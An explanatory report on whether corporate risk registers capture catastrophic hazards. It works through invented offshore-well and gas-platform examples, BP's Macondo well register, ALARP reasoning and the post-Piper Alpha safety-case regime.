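# Do Corporate Risk Registers Capture Catastrophic Hazards?

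## What risk registers and safety cases are

A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong in a project or a company. Each entry usually includes an estimate of how likely the event is and how bad it would be, the name of the person responsible for dealing with it, and what that person plans to do. Registers range from a spreadsheet that one engineer keeps for one job to a database used to prepare papers for a board of directors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards for industry, defines a register as a "record of information about identified risks". *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same definition and recommends that registers become the usual way to communicate risk inside an organisation.

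A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system, such as one oil platform or one nuclear reactor, is acceptably safe for a particular use. A company that runs dangerous plant may well keep both a risk register and safety cases.

A catastrophic hazard is a source of harm that is unlikely to hurt anyone in a given year but could kill many people or do comparable damage. People disagree about whether risk registers capture these hazards, partly over the evidence and partly because those who write registers and those who inspect chemical plants mean different things by "risk".

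### The columns of a register

The table below shows three rows from an invented risk register for a team about to drill an offshore well. Likelihood and impact both run from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1% over the life of the project, and a 5 means the event will probably happen. An impact of 1 means a trivial cost, and a 5 means several deaths or a loss above $100 million.

| What could happen | Cause | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Owner | Response | Remaining risk | Next review |
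|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel casing arrives late and the rig stands idle | Only one supplier | 4 | 2 | 8 | Logistics manager | Order six weeks earlier; find a second supplier | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 March |
| Drill pipe sticks in the hole | Unstable rock closes in around the pipe | 3 | 3 | 9 | Drilling engineer | Adjust the drilling fluid; keep recovery tools on board | 2 × 3 = 6 | 15 March |
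| Blowout: oil and gas escape from the well out of control | High-pressure gas enters the well and the barriers against it fail | 1 | 5 | 5 | Well manager | Test the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that can seal the well; rehearse shutting the well in | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 June |

NIST recommends that a risk description cover a whole scenario, with the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make it worse, the thing affected and the result. In its example, a building crew cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, so a data centre loses its connection and the company can't use its financial systems. Many registers put the cause in a separate column because the response usually has to address the cause, and an entry that said only "blowout" would give the risk's owner little to act on.

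Likelihood and impact are estimates, which some teams express in words or bands, as in the table, and others as probabilities and sums of money. The score is the product of the two, which NIST calls "exposure" and other frameworks call the level of risk. A risk matrix is a grid with the likelihood bands along one side and the impact bands along the other. In the example, the blowout has the lowest score of the three, below a late delivery of pipe. People have long disputed whether that is a fault in the arithmetic or a fair reflection of a remote event.

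The owner is the person who is accountable for a row in the register. The 2009 edition of ISO's risk standard defined a risk owner as someone with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk, and a marked-up copy of ISO's *Risk management* (2018) still shows that wording. A well manager who is accountable for a blowout but cannot order the drilling to stop lacks the authority this definition requires.

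NIST uses three columns for the response, giving its type (such as reducing or accepting the risk), a short description, and its cost. Remaining, or "residual", risk is what the team expects to be left once the response is in place. "Inherent" risk is the level that would exist if nobody had done anything. The first score in most registers falls somewhere between the two, since a company has nearly always taken some precautions before it writes the register. In the table, the blowout's remaining score is the same as its first score. Its likelihood was already in the bottom band, so neither a better blowout preventer nor a slightly worse one would change the score.

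Managers then compare the remaining risk with their risk tolerance, the most risk the organisation says it will accept. NIST distinguishes this from risk appetite, which is broader and vaguer. In its example, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance, which can be checked, is that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes.

The review date is when the owner must next look at the row. NIST's template has a "status" column instead and puts the date of the next assessment in a separate "risk detail record", along with the assumptions behind the scores and the names of the people who took part in the decision. The split is meant to keep the register short, but anyone who reads only the register sees the scores without the reasoning.

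### From the project to the board

The team's list is a project register. The company also keeps an enterprise register, which covers the whole business and goes to its most senior officers and its board. Large organisations may have several layers in between, and often have a risk profile at the top. NIST, using the US Office of Management and Budget's definition, describes a profile as a ranked list of the most significant risks rather than a complete inventory. The documents that directors see can therefore omit a blowout that the drilling team has recorded.

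*Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion guide, describes in detail how rows move from lower registers to higher ones. Staff first copy the lower registers into one file and give every row an identifier, so that a reader can trace it back to its origin. They then convert the rows to a common format, combine similar rows and remove those that do not belong at the higher level. These steps are generic, but the guide covers computer security, so it is evidence of how merging works and not of what oil companies do.

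Each of these steps can lose information. In the conversion, Quinn and colleagues allow staff to drop columns that are not relevant to the next level and to collapse two columns into one, for example by multiplying likelihood by impact and keeping only the product. For the invented well, the blowout scores 1 × 5, or 5. A permit form that will almost certainly arrive a day late, at trivial cost, scores 5 × 1, which is also 5, so a director who sees only the product cannot distinguish the two.

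Merging risks into one row also loses information, though less obviously. Quinn and colleagues describe three units that have each recorded the theft of sensitive files: business documents in one, patient records in another, and employees' financial details in the third. A manager combines these into one representative row. They warn that the row must still include the kind of information at stake, because the likelihood and the damage may differ for each. The offshore equivalent would be to combine a blowout, a helicopter crash and a gas leak into "major offshore incident". The precautions against the three have almost nothing in common, and the owner of the merged row would struggle to check any of them.

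The merged row also needs a new likelihood. One method in the guide is a three-point estimate, which takes the lowest figure from the original rows as the best case, the highest as the worst case and the mean of the others as the most likely. Suppose a company drills fifty wells in a year and every team puts its chance of a blowout at 1 in 1,000. All three figures are then 1 in 1,000, and so is the merged figure. But if the wells are independent, the company's chance of at least one blowout is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%, which is almost fifty times the merged figure. A statistician would catch this error, and the guide mentions that some organisations have people with actuarial experience for the job, but others will leave it to a manager with a spreadsheet.

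Quinn and colleagues also expect staff to leave some risks out entirely when they combine data for the next level, because the risks happen "so infrequently" or would do too little damage. Read literally, the "or" means that rarity alone is enough to exclude a risk, however bad it would be. They also advise removing items that are really vulnerabilities or audit findings, once staff have discussed them with the register's owner. This makes sense for a list of risks. On a rig, though, a blowout preventer that failed its last test would count as an audit finding, and that failure is about the most useful thing a director could know about the register's blowout entry.

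The same guide has remedies for most of this. Leaders can set rules for escalation, any manager can look at the original registers, and the guide includes a warning that formulas are no substitute for experience and judgement. A company could keep the blowout from being dropped on the way to the board by requiring that any event capable of killing several people be reported there, whatever its score.

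### Risk and hazard

All of this assumes that the blowout is in the project register. That depends partly on what the team means by "risk".

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and a "consequence" is the outcome of an event that affects objectives. The definition is also used well outside business planning. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces it in full. The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body for project managers, has a similar definition, quoted by Hillson (2014) in *How to manage the risks you didn't know you were taking*, in which a risk is "an uncertain event or condition" that would have "a positive or negative effect on a project's objectives". The impact column in a risk register is also tied to objectives, since PMI (2024), in its lexicon of project terms,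 defines impact as a measure of the effect on one or more objectives. Under both definitions, something counts as a risk because of the effect it would have on somebody's goals.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whatever its effect on the company's goals. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the examples of water on a staircase, loud noise and asbestos dust. High-pressure gas under the seabed is also a hazard, and would be one even if the drilling company had no budget, schedule or plans. HSE defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard will actually cause its harm, together with a measure of that harm. This definition does not refer to the company's objectives either.

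Under both the ISO and PMI definitions, any company that counts keeping its workers alive among its objectives must treat a blowout as a risk. InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, an archive of the older ISO vocabulary, includes a note that explicitly lists "financial, health and safety, and environmental goals" as examples of objectives. ISO dropped the examples in 2018 and kept the general statement that objectives can have different aspects and categories. The meaning did not change, but the examples might have reminded a busy project manager to consider health and safety.

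Hillson, a consultant on project risk, says most practitioners understand "risk" more narrowly than the definitions do, as future events that would hurt the budget or the schedule. This is his impression, given in a conference paper without survey evidence. To widen project managers' thinking, he proposes a chart of the ways a risk can matter, with time, cost, and scope or quality at the top for every project. Even this broader approach leaves each team to add other headings, including safety, if the project's objectives call for them.

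The two vocabularies lead to different searches. A team that begins with its objectives asks what might stop the well from being finished on time and on budget, and quickly identifies the late casing. A team that begins with hazards asks what on the rig could kill people, and identifies the gas first. With enough care both teams could produce the same list, but they probably would not if they had only an afternoon and a spreadsheet.

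### Catastrophic hazards, barriers and ALARP

Industrial regulators usually use the term "major accident hazard" for what this report calls a catastrophic hazard. The term covers the gas under a well but not a wet staircase, even though wet staircases hurt far more people in an ordinary year.

Safety specialists make a similar distinction between process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, and personal safety, which means preventing falls, cuts and similar injuries. A company needs both, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. Handrails and gloves, for example, don't control gas pressure. Personal injuries are also common enough that managers can track improvement with monthly counts. Blowouts are too rare for this, since a rig can go decades without one.

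Barriers are the equipment and procedures that stop a catastrophic hazard from causing an accident or limit the damage if it does. On the invented well, the weight of the drilling fluid holds the gas down, the cemented casing seals off the rock, and the blowout preventer can close the well if gas still gets in. An evacuation drill is also a barrier because it limits the number of deaths.

Under British law, a company has enough barriers when the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It must keep reducing the risk until the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, which requires the company to show this "gross disproportion" if it declines a precaution. HSE cites the judgment as the main authority for the rule in its guidance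 on cost-benefit analysis.

HSE gives its staff two extreme examples, in which spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously out of proportion, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously not. The second case is easy to judge partly because it leaves out the probability of the explosion. HSE then acknowledges that real decisions weigh continuing costs against small chances of an accident.

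A hypothetical example shows what "grossly" adds. Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of that explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the plant will run for twenty years. The valve would save an average of 150 × 0.0009 × 20, or 2.7 lives. At a round £2 million per life, the benefit is £5.4 million. If the valve costs £10 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company must still install it unless £10 million is grossly disproportionate to £5.4 million, and the company would struggle to argue that a ratio of less than two meets that standard. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but it holds that the larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion a company may have to bear, which favours spending on catastrophic hazards.

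Inspectors seldom need calculations like these, because HSE usually just compares a company's precautions with recognised good practice. It reserves formal analysis mainly for high-hazard industries and for new technologies with potentially serious consequences. ALARP does not require zero risk or every conceivable barrier. HSE tells its staff that some risks will lead to harm even where a company has done everything the law requires.

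In a safety case, a company makes this argument in writing. HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025) advises inspectors of hazardous installations on how to judge whether risks are ALARP when they assess a safety case. According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, the regulator's staff should look for such a demonstration in unusual work for which no good practice exists yet, and wherever there is "a risk of a disaster", as at petrochemical and nuclear plants. The blowout was one of three rows in the invented register, with a score of 5 and a review in June. In a safety case for the same rig, it would be one of the main subjects, and the company would have to convince a sceptical reader, with evidence about each barrier, that the precautions are good enough.

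People who have looked at how companies handle catastrophic hazards disagree about whether risk registers capture them. Some say registers leave these hazards out because the people who compile registers think in terms of cost and schedule. Others say a register is the wrong place to look for catastrophic hazards because they need their own safety case. A third group says the hazards are in the register, often in plain words, but nobody acts on them.

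## The view that registers leave catastrophic hazards out

The best evidence for this view comes from the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. BP had hired the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and its crew from Transocean, and another contractor, Halliburton, pumped the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well. The cement failed, and on 20 April oil and gas came up the well and exploded on the rig, killing eleven men. Almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over the next 87 days.

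Investigators later obtained the risk register that BP's engineers had written for the well. None of its entries was classed as a safety risk.

### What the Macondo register contained

In January 2009 BP issued a company standard telling each of its facilities to keep a register of its risks, with a plan for managing them. The engineers on its Macondo well kept theirs in a spreadsheet. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, the offshore regulator of the time, described it in its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011). The engineers had listed 23 risks and could choose among eight categories for each: health and safety, environmental, reputation, cost, schedule, production, reserves and net present value. They used only cost, schedule and production. They filed a "well control" problem under cost. Such a problem is a failure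 to hold back the pressure of the oil and gas, and a blowout is the worst kind.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, reports in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) that the team rated this entry's impact "medium", meaning a loss of $1 million to $3 million. The team based the rating on comparable events in its own experience. The Board concluded that the engineers had in mind a hole they would have to abandon, presumably because the drill pipe had stuck or the drilling fluid had drained into the rock, rather than a blowout. Both of those problems occurred earlier in the drilling at Macondo. Another entry covered uncertainty about the pressure in the rock, and so a possible "kick", an inflow of oil or gas into the well. The team treated that as controllable too, and again rated the cost as medium.

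What the team had to do next depended on this rating. BP's risk matrix included what it called an ALARP tool, but for risks in this middle band the tool required a reduction only "where cost beneficial". That is an ordinary cost-benefit test, which is weaker than the "gross disproportion" test in British law. The $3 million ceiling also limited how much BP could justify spending to prevent a well control problem. The most it could justify was $3 million if the problem was certain to happen, and $300,000 if the chance was one in ten. BP accepted the risk and proposed no further action. The Board found no document showing that anyone at BP had analysed whether the safeguards against a loss of well control would work.

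The register also went out of date. John Guide, who led BP's wells team for the rig, testified that his colleagues used it throughout the drilling, but the Bureau's panel found that they had done no risk analysis with it after 20 June 2009, ten months before the blowout. The Chemical Safety Board seems to date the register later, saying the team completed it in January 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's account. Even if the later date is right, the engineers had finished the register at least eleven weeks before the accident, and many of the important decisions came after that.

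One of those decisions was to use six centralisers when BP could have used 21. Centralisers hold the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP also cancelled a test called a cement bond log, which might have shown that the cement was bad. The panel listed seven such decisions, all of which saved money and rig time, and judged that five increased the risk. It found no evidence that BP's team had put any of the cost-cutting decisions through the register or the company's other formal risk assessments. It also named eight continuing hazards that the engineers had failed to evaluate or pass on. These included the lack of a second barrier above the cement and the loss of more than 3,000 barrels of drilling fluid into the rock around the oil, a sign that cementing might go wrong there.

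The panel found no one at BP who said they were trading safety for money. But its report, as quoted in Business Insurance (2011), called BP's failure to fully assess these operational decisions "a contributing cause" of the blowout. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) from the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reached a similar conclusion. It accepts that offshore companies routinely look for ways to save rig time, but criticizes BP for having no management process that reliably checked whether a saving had made the well more dangerous.

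### The argument from objectives

Macondo is one case, but there is a general argument for expecting registers to look like this one:

1. A risk register lists events that threaten a team's objectives.
2. The objectives of a project team are to finish on time and within budget.
3. So a disaster gets into a project register only as a cost or a delay.

The opening premise is close to the ISO and PMI definitions of risk, and it also describes what BP told its drillers to do. The Macondo team used Beyond the Best, a process BP had developed in 2001 to make drilling more efficient. The Chemical Safety Board notes that the process defined risks as "uncertain future events" that could affect "the delivery of well objectives".

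The premise about time and budget is weaker. BP's stated safety goal was to have no accidents and do no harm to people, and the Macondo form had a health and safety category. The engineers could therefore have followed Beyond the Best fully and still recorded the well control problem as a danger to life.

Someone defending the argument could reply that a team's real objectives are the ones its managers ask about, whatever the policy says. BP did judge its drilling staff partly on cost. The unused category would then support the argument, because the engineers had 23 opportunities to choose "health and safety" and never did. I think this reply is mostly right, but it makes the argument about how a particular team was managed rather than about registers as such. A team whose managers asked about blowouts every week might fill in the same spreadsheet quite differently.

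The conclusion also does not quite follow from the result at Macondo. Even if a blowout enters the register only as a cost, that cost is so large that the blowout should have been at the top of the register on financial grounds alone. Two years after the accident, BP expected to pay more than $40 billion in compensation and fines, according to *Decisões desastrosas* (Hopkins, 2022), the Portuguese edition of a 2012 book on the blowout by Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents. That is over 13,000 times the top of the "medium" band. Even if the chance of a blowout had been only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would have been $4 million, which is more than the engineers thought the event would cost if it happened.

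Thinking in terms of cost does not by itself explain the medium rating. The explanation also depends on people estimating the cost of an event from the versions they have seen. The Macondo engineers had seen well control problems that cost a few million dollars, and they wrote down that amount. Thinking about objectives probably made this more likely, because someone looking for threats to the schedule will remember the last problem that delayed a well. But the underlying difficulty is that blowouts are rare, and most engineers have never been through one.

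This affects how a company should fix its register. Adding a safety category to the form would not have helped at Macondo, because the form already had one. Requiring every entry to describe the worst credible outcome, including the number of people it could kill, would have made it harder to enter just "medium, $1–3 million".

### How commercial risk displaced safety risk

Hopkins explains in more detail why the engineers did not think about safety. In one of several emails that look damning, the engineer Brett Cocales wrote of the decision to use six centralisers, "who cares, it's done, end of story, we'll probably be fine", and added that Guide was right about the "risk/reward equation". Hopkins thinks many readers misread this as proof that BP's staff had knowingly gambled with lives.

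According to Hopkins, "risk" at BP usually meant commercial risk, and BP's leaders thought it was good to take commercial risks. He cites a 2007 speech in which Andy Inglis, the head of exploration and production, put taking large risks for matching rewards first among the strengths of a big oil company. Inglis was talking about exploration and investment, not about endangering crews. Hopkins argues that the Macondo engineers thought about their well in the same commercial terms.

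The cement is his main example. The engineers chose a well design that was cheaper and would make it easier to start production later, but was harder to cement. They had to use a small volume of cement, pump it slowly, and lighten it with nitrogen foam, which can be unstable. They knew that this made a bad cement job more likely. If that happened, they planned to punch holes in the casing and squeeze in more cement, as they had already done twice higher up in the same well. BP stood to save or lose millions of dollars on the gamble, but the engineers didn't think anyone's life was at stake.

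This reasoning works only if a team always finds out when its cement has failed. At Macondo, the engineers declared the cement job a success because as much fluid seemed to be coming out of the top of the well as they were pumping in. That suggested the cement had not leaked into the surrounding rock, but it did not show whether the foamed cement had broken down, whether channels of drilling fluid remained beside the casing, or whether the cement had become contaminated on its way down. The engineers sent the contractors who would have run the bond log back to shore. From then on, the commercial risk was also a safety risk, but nobody on the team was treating it as one.

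Hopkins reports that some specialists think it was reasonable to assume somebody would notice bad cement, since crews carry out further tests before they leave a well. He is less forgiving. A study by the regulator had found that cementing problems were among the most significant factors in Gulf blowouts between 1992 and 2006, which suggests that companies often miss them. Another operator told him that it assumes its cement has failed until a log shows otherwise. I find Hopkins more persuasive, because a company that relies on a later test to catch its mistakes should at least ask how often that test misses them.

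Hopkins also draws on testimony from the official hearings. One witness agreed that using six centralisers was a "risk-based" decision, then denied that 21 would have been safer. Hopkins argues that the questioner meant danger to people while the witness meant money. Another witness, asked whether a cement bond log would have reduced the risk to workplace safety, said he did not know. These exchanges fit the theory well but are weaker as proof of it, because people testifying about a fatal accident have strong reason not to admit that they saw a danger and accepted it.

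Before drilling began, the team recorded in the register that the cement might fail to seal off the oil and gas. It planned to respond with a suitable cement design and slow pumping, which would keep the pressure down and stop cement from escaping into the rock. Hopkins points out that nobody assessed the risks this response created, including the foam. Five days before the blowout, BP staff prepared a document authorising the final design. By then they had narrowed the risk to a loss of fluid during cementing and no longer considered the other ways the cement could fail.

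The register therefore included the beginnings of the blowout, in its entries on cement, rock pressure and well control. The team left out the rest of the sequence, in which gas reaches the rig, catches fire and kills people. NIST's advice to describe a whole scenario is meant to prevent this kind of omission.

### BP's other list

The main objection to using Macondo as evidence is that BP had clearly identified blowouts in a separate process for catastrophic hazards.

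BP had set out its Major Accident Risk process in 2008, after deciding that its usual methods did not deal well with rare, severe events. According to the Chemical Safety Board, staff listed the major accidents that could happen at a site or a group of sites, estimated how likely each one was and what its consequences would be, and examined the controls that might prevent it or limit the damage. They were then supposed to show that the total risk was falling over time. The head of each operation was accountable for getting the study done.

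In January 2010, three months before the Deepwater Horizon accident, BP identified blowouts and the loss of a drilling riser as the two highest major accident risks for its drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A riser is the long pipe that connects a floating rig to the well on the seabed. BP rated both risks at severity level D or above, on a scale where D meant three or more deaths and A meant a hundred or more, and it placed the Deepwater Horizon in the "high risk" category. The Macondo team's spreadsheet instead listed a well control problem as a cost of up to $3 million.

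This shows that BP knew about the hazard, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim about registers, because the knowledge never reached the people drilling the well. BP did not carry out a major accident study for the Deepwater Horizon or any other rig it hired. Its plans for checking barriers and responding to a loss of control applied only to rigs it owned, and it owned only one drilling rig in the Gulf, Thunder Horse. Contractors ran the rest, so BP had exempted most of its Gulf drilling from the process it had designed for blowouts.

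BP's own rules did not require this exemption, since they instructed BP to "endeavor" to carry out a study with the contractor. In September 2009, BP and Transocean amended their contract to include a requirement to identify and assess major accident hazards, but it was not due to take effect until September 2010, five months after the rig sank.

The Board thinks a joint study could have made a difference. In a 2009 review of its well control incidents, Transocean had called "riser unloading" its biggest concern. In riser unloading, gas gets into the riser, expands as it rises and throws the fluid above it onto the rig. Transocean had recorded six cases in the previous year, and it recommended treating every sign of a kick as real and closing the well quickly. On 20 April the crew members and BP's supervisors explained away a failed pressure test and then missed further signs that the well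 was flowing. A joint study might have changed how they reacted, or BP might have filed it without the crew ever hearing of it.

The NIST guidance on merging registers deals mainly with information that gets lost on its way up from a project team to the board. At BP, information also needed to travel down. Somebody should have checked the Macondo spreadsheet for the unit's top-ranked accident and asked why it was missing. None of the investigators describes a BP procedure that required this.

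Another point in defence of risk registers is that BP was already replacing the form the Macondo team used. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had begun to introduce a new management system that required a register, updated every year, with specific measures to reduce safety and environmental risks. BP had scheduled the Gulf unit to adopt the matching risk practice in June 2010. The Bureau's panel faulted the Macondo engineers for using a spreadsheet instead of BP's recommended web-based tool, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the Gulf drilling unit did not have to switch to the tool until after they had written their register. Either way, Macondo is evidence of how an old and badly designed process performed. A better register might have done better, although the engineers would still have had to use the safety category.

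### How far one case generalises

Hopkins regards the accident as a failure of the drilling industry, not just of BP, which had a poor safety record. Transocean and Halliburton also made mistakes without which it would not have happened. A report by the US National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council similarly found that the industry and its regulators had concentrated more on exploration and production than on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011). This makes it more likely that other drilling companies had registers like BP's, but the finding is about priorities, which don't determine whether a company's register is complete. The operator that assumed its cement had failed shows that practice within the industry varied.

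*Roads to Ruin* (Atkins, Fitzsimmons, Parsons and Punter, 2011), published the year after the blowout, is a broader study of why large companies get into serious trouble. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, commissioned it from researchers at Cass Business School in London. Its 18 case studies cover 23 events, including the Texas City explosion, a fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, several British train crashes, the frauds at Enron and the near-collapse of the insurer AIG. Six of the companies failed, but governments kept three of those in business by rescuing or effectively nationalising them.

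The researchers traced these crises to seven underlying weaknesses, most of which they considered beyond the reach of ordinary risk analysis. The weaknesses include directors who do not understand the business, bad incentives, and information that does not reach the board. Another is a risk "glass ceiling", their term for the inability of risk managers and internal auditors to report on dangers that people above them create. Hank Greenberg, AIG's chief executive, had chosen its board over many years, largely from friends, former politicians and former officials, and the researchers doubted that it could have challenged him.

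The argument from objectives can be extended to the person who sets them. An employee can list whatever threatens the boss's objectives, but is unlikely to list the boss. Although the spreadsheet allows such an entry, most people would not write "the chief executive's judgement" in a document the chief executive will read, and even fewer would put their own name beside it in the owner column.

*Roads to Ruin* has serious limits as evidence about registers, though. Leaving a dominant chief executive off a register is different from leaving off high-pressure gas, which any drilling engineer can name without fear of being sacked. Atkins and colleagues left out Deepwater Horizon because the facts were still unsettled. More importantly, they chose companies that had suffered a crisis and did not compare them with similar companies that had not. Plenty of successful companies have weak boards and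 bad incentives. The researchers leave open whether weak leadership causes such crises and suggest further work on the question.

The Macondo risk register has the same problem. Companies normally keep their registers private, but the public can read this one because it became an exhibit in the litigation that followed the blowout. If outsiders mostly see registers after disasters, they will get a distorted picture of what ordinary registers contain, and the distortion can be large.

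Suppose that 10,000 wells each have a risk register, and that 9,000 of the registers properly describe a blowout while 1,000 do not. Suppose also that a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blowing out if its register covers blowouts, and a 1 in 100 chance if it doesn't. We would then expect nine blowouts in the first group and ten in the second. Investigators who read the registers for those 19 wells would find that more than half had left the hazard out, even though nine in ten of all the registers included it.

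Suppose instead that 9,000 of the 10,000 registers leave blowouts out, but that this doesn't affect safety, so every well has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blowout. We would expect ten blowouts, nine of them at wells with incomplete registers. Investigators would again find that most of the registers they opened had left the hazard out, even though omission is common and harmless in this imaginary industry and was rare and very dangerous in the first. We can't tell which of the two the real industry resembles by looking only at registers from disasters, and Macondo supplies just one of those.

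Hindsight makes this worse. Investigators who read a register after a blowout know which risk to look for. The Macondo engineers had to choose their 23 risks from everything that might go wrong with a deepwater well, and most of what they left out never happened. That is a weak excuse for omitting blowouts, which BP had ranked among its worst Gulf drilling risks, though it would be a better one for a company whose disaster nobody had thought of.

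Published annual reports only partly solve the problem. Many large companies list their principal risks in them, whether or not they have had an accident, so a researcher could compare companies fairly. But those lists resemble the risk profile at the top of a company. Managers have selected and merged the entries, and they write them for investors. As BP's two lists show, an oil company could easily tell its shareholders about blowouts every year while its drilling teams recorded only delays.

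A better test would be to take a random sample of project registers written before work began and count how many describe an accident that kills people. A regulator with the power to demand documents could do this in a few months. The count would show how common the omission is, but finding out whether it causes accidents would take far longer because blowouts are rare.

The closest evidence to such a test is a draft risk management plan from BP's own Gulf drilling unit, dated 1 January 2010. The unit prepared it by interviewing its team leaders and the staff responsible for managing risk. The Chemical Safety Board reports that the draft described the use of Beyond the Best as fragmented, with nobody clearly accountable for it. The draft also found that in many cases teams had left major hazards out of their registers and so had not dealt with them as BP expected. We know about the draft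 only because of the litigation, but its findings concern the unit's registers in general, and it was written before the blowout, so hindsight could not have influenced it. It gives no count and covers only one unit of one company. Still, it is good evidence that the Macondo register was not an exception, and that BP had been told of the problem before the fatal blowout.

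## The view that catastrophic hazards belong in a separate safety case

Some argue that nobody should have expected the Macondo register to cover a blowout. Project teams keep registers to help them finish on time and within budget. Preventing a blowout takes different specialists, different methods and much more detail than a register entry can hold. Many safety regulators and process safety engineers therefore want companies to analyse catastrophic hazards in a safety case, which an outsider then checks. On this view, if a company does this properly, it doesn't matter whether the project register mentions blowouts.

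Macondo is not evidence for or against this view, because American rules did not require a safety case there and BP had not applied its own Major Accident Risk process to the rig. Britain has required offshore safety cases since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988, condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, leaked and exploded. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* attributes the leak to crews working on a pump and a related safety valve at the same time. Pipelines connecting the platform to nearby platforms then ruptured, causing three more explosions. Within two hours 167 people were dead, and 61 survived.

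Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He sharply criticised Occidental and the Department of Energy's safety inspectors (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990), and he wanted HSE to take over responsibility for offshore safety. Barrell (1992) records that the government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. The oil companies did not resist the main ones. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*, their trade association had proposed a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry.

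The nuclear industry introduced safety cases in the 1950s, according to a podcast by the safety researchers Provan and Rae. Britain's 1992 offshore regulations required the company in charge of each platform or mobile rig to send a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), as HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains. The company had to demonstrate that it managed safety adequately and that it had reduced the risk to workers from major accident hazards to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or would do so. After 30 November 1995, it was illegal to operate a platform or rig in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed safety cases for the most capable AI systems.

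This shifted the burden of proof from the inspector to the company. Under detailed rules, an inspector who thinks a platform is dangerous has to find a rule that the company has broken. Under the new regulations, the company had to convince the inspector that the platform was safe. Detailed rules did not disappear, though. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the regime at HSE, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Cullen recommended a mixture of rules and goals.

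### A safety case for a gas leak

Suppose a company runs a North Sea platform where two crews of 100 take turns on board, so 200 people share the risk. Compressors raise natural gas to a high pressure and send it ashore through a pipeline. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are typical.

The company starts by identifying hazards. Engineers, operators and maintenance staff go through the drawings one section at a time and ask what would happen if, say, the pressure rose too high, a valve stuck, or someone opened a joint with gas still in the pipe. They record each hazard in a log. The log looks much like a risk register, but because they start from hazards, they include a large gas leak whatever its effect on the budget.

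The team then draws the leak as a bow-tie diagram. The knot in the middle is the escape of a large amount of gas. Possible causes fan out to the left, and possible consequences, from a harmless cloud to a fire in the living quarters, fan out to the right. Each line from a cause to the knot crosses the barriers that should prevent the leak, and each line from the knot to a consequence crosses the barriers that should limit the harm. The diagram can stay in use once the platform is running. The Norwegian company Statoil used one to track the condition of individual barriers, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

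Next, the team estimates how often gas would get past each layer of barriers.

| Event | Assumption | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Joint leaks after maintenance | Crews open 50 joints a year and reassemble 1 in 500 badly; a pressure test misses 1 bad joint in 10 | 0.01 |
| Corroded pipe bursts | A pipe becomes dangerously thin 0.04 times a year; inspectors miss 1 in 10 | 0.004 |
| Excess pressure bursts a pipe | Pressure rises too high 0.6 times a year; the relief valve fails 1 time in 100 | 0.006 |
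| Large gas leak from any cause | Sum of the three rows above | 0.02 |
| Leak continues | Detectors and shut-off valves fail 1 time in 10 | 0.002 |
| Gas ignites | 1 time in 10, since the equipment nearby is designed not to spark | 0.0002 |
| Fire reaches the living quarters | Water sprays fail 1 time in 4 | 0.00005 |

The platform should therefore have a large leak about once in 50 years, and a fire in the living quarters about once in 20,000. If such a fire would kill 40 people, and a fire that the sprays contain would kill two, the average is (0.00005 × 40) + (0.00015 × 2), or 0.0023 deaths a year. This ignores leaks that the valves shut off quickly. With 200 workers, each has a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 87,000.

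The company compares this figure with its tolerability limits. Suppose it uses two familiar British limits, under which no worker may face a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year and a risk below 1 in a million needs little further analysis. The limits apply to a worker's total risk, so the company has to add the risks from blowouts, helicopter crashes and everything else that could kill someone. If the total is 1 in 5,000, which is between the two limits, the company may operate only if it shows that the risk is ALARP. An individual limit treats forty deaths in one fire like forty separate deaths, so a company may also set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

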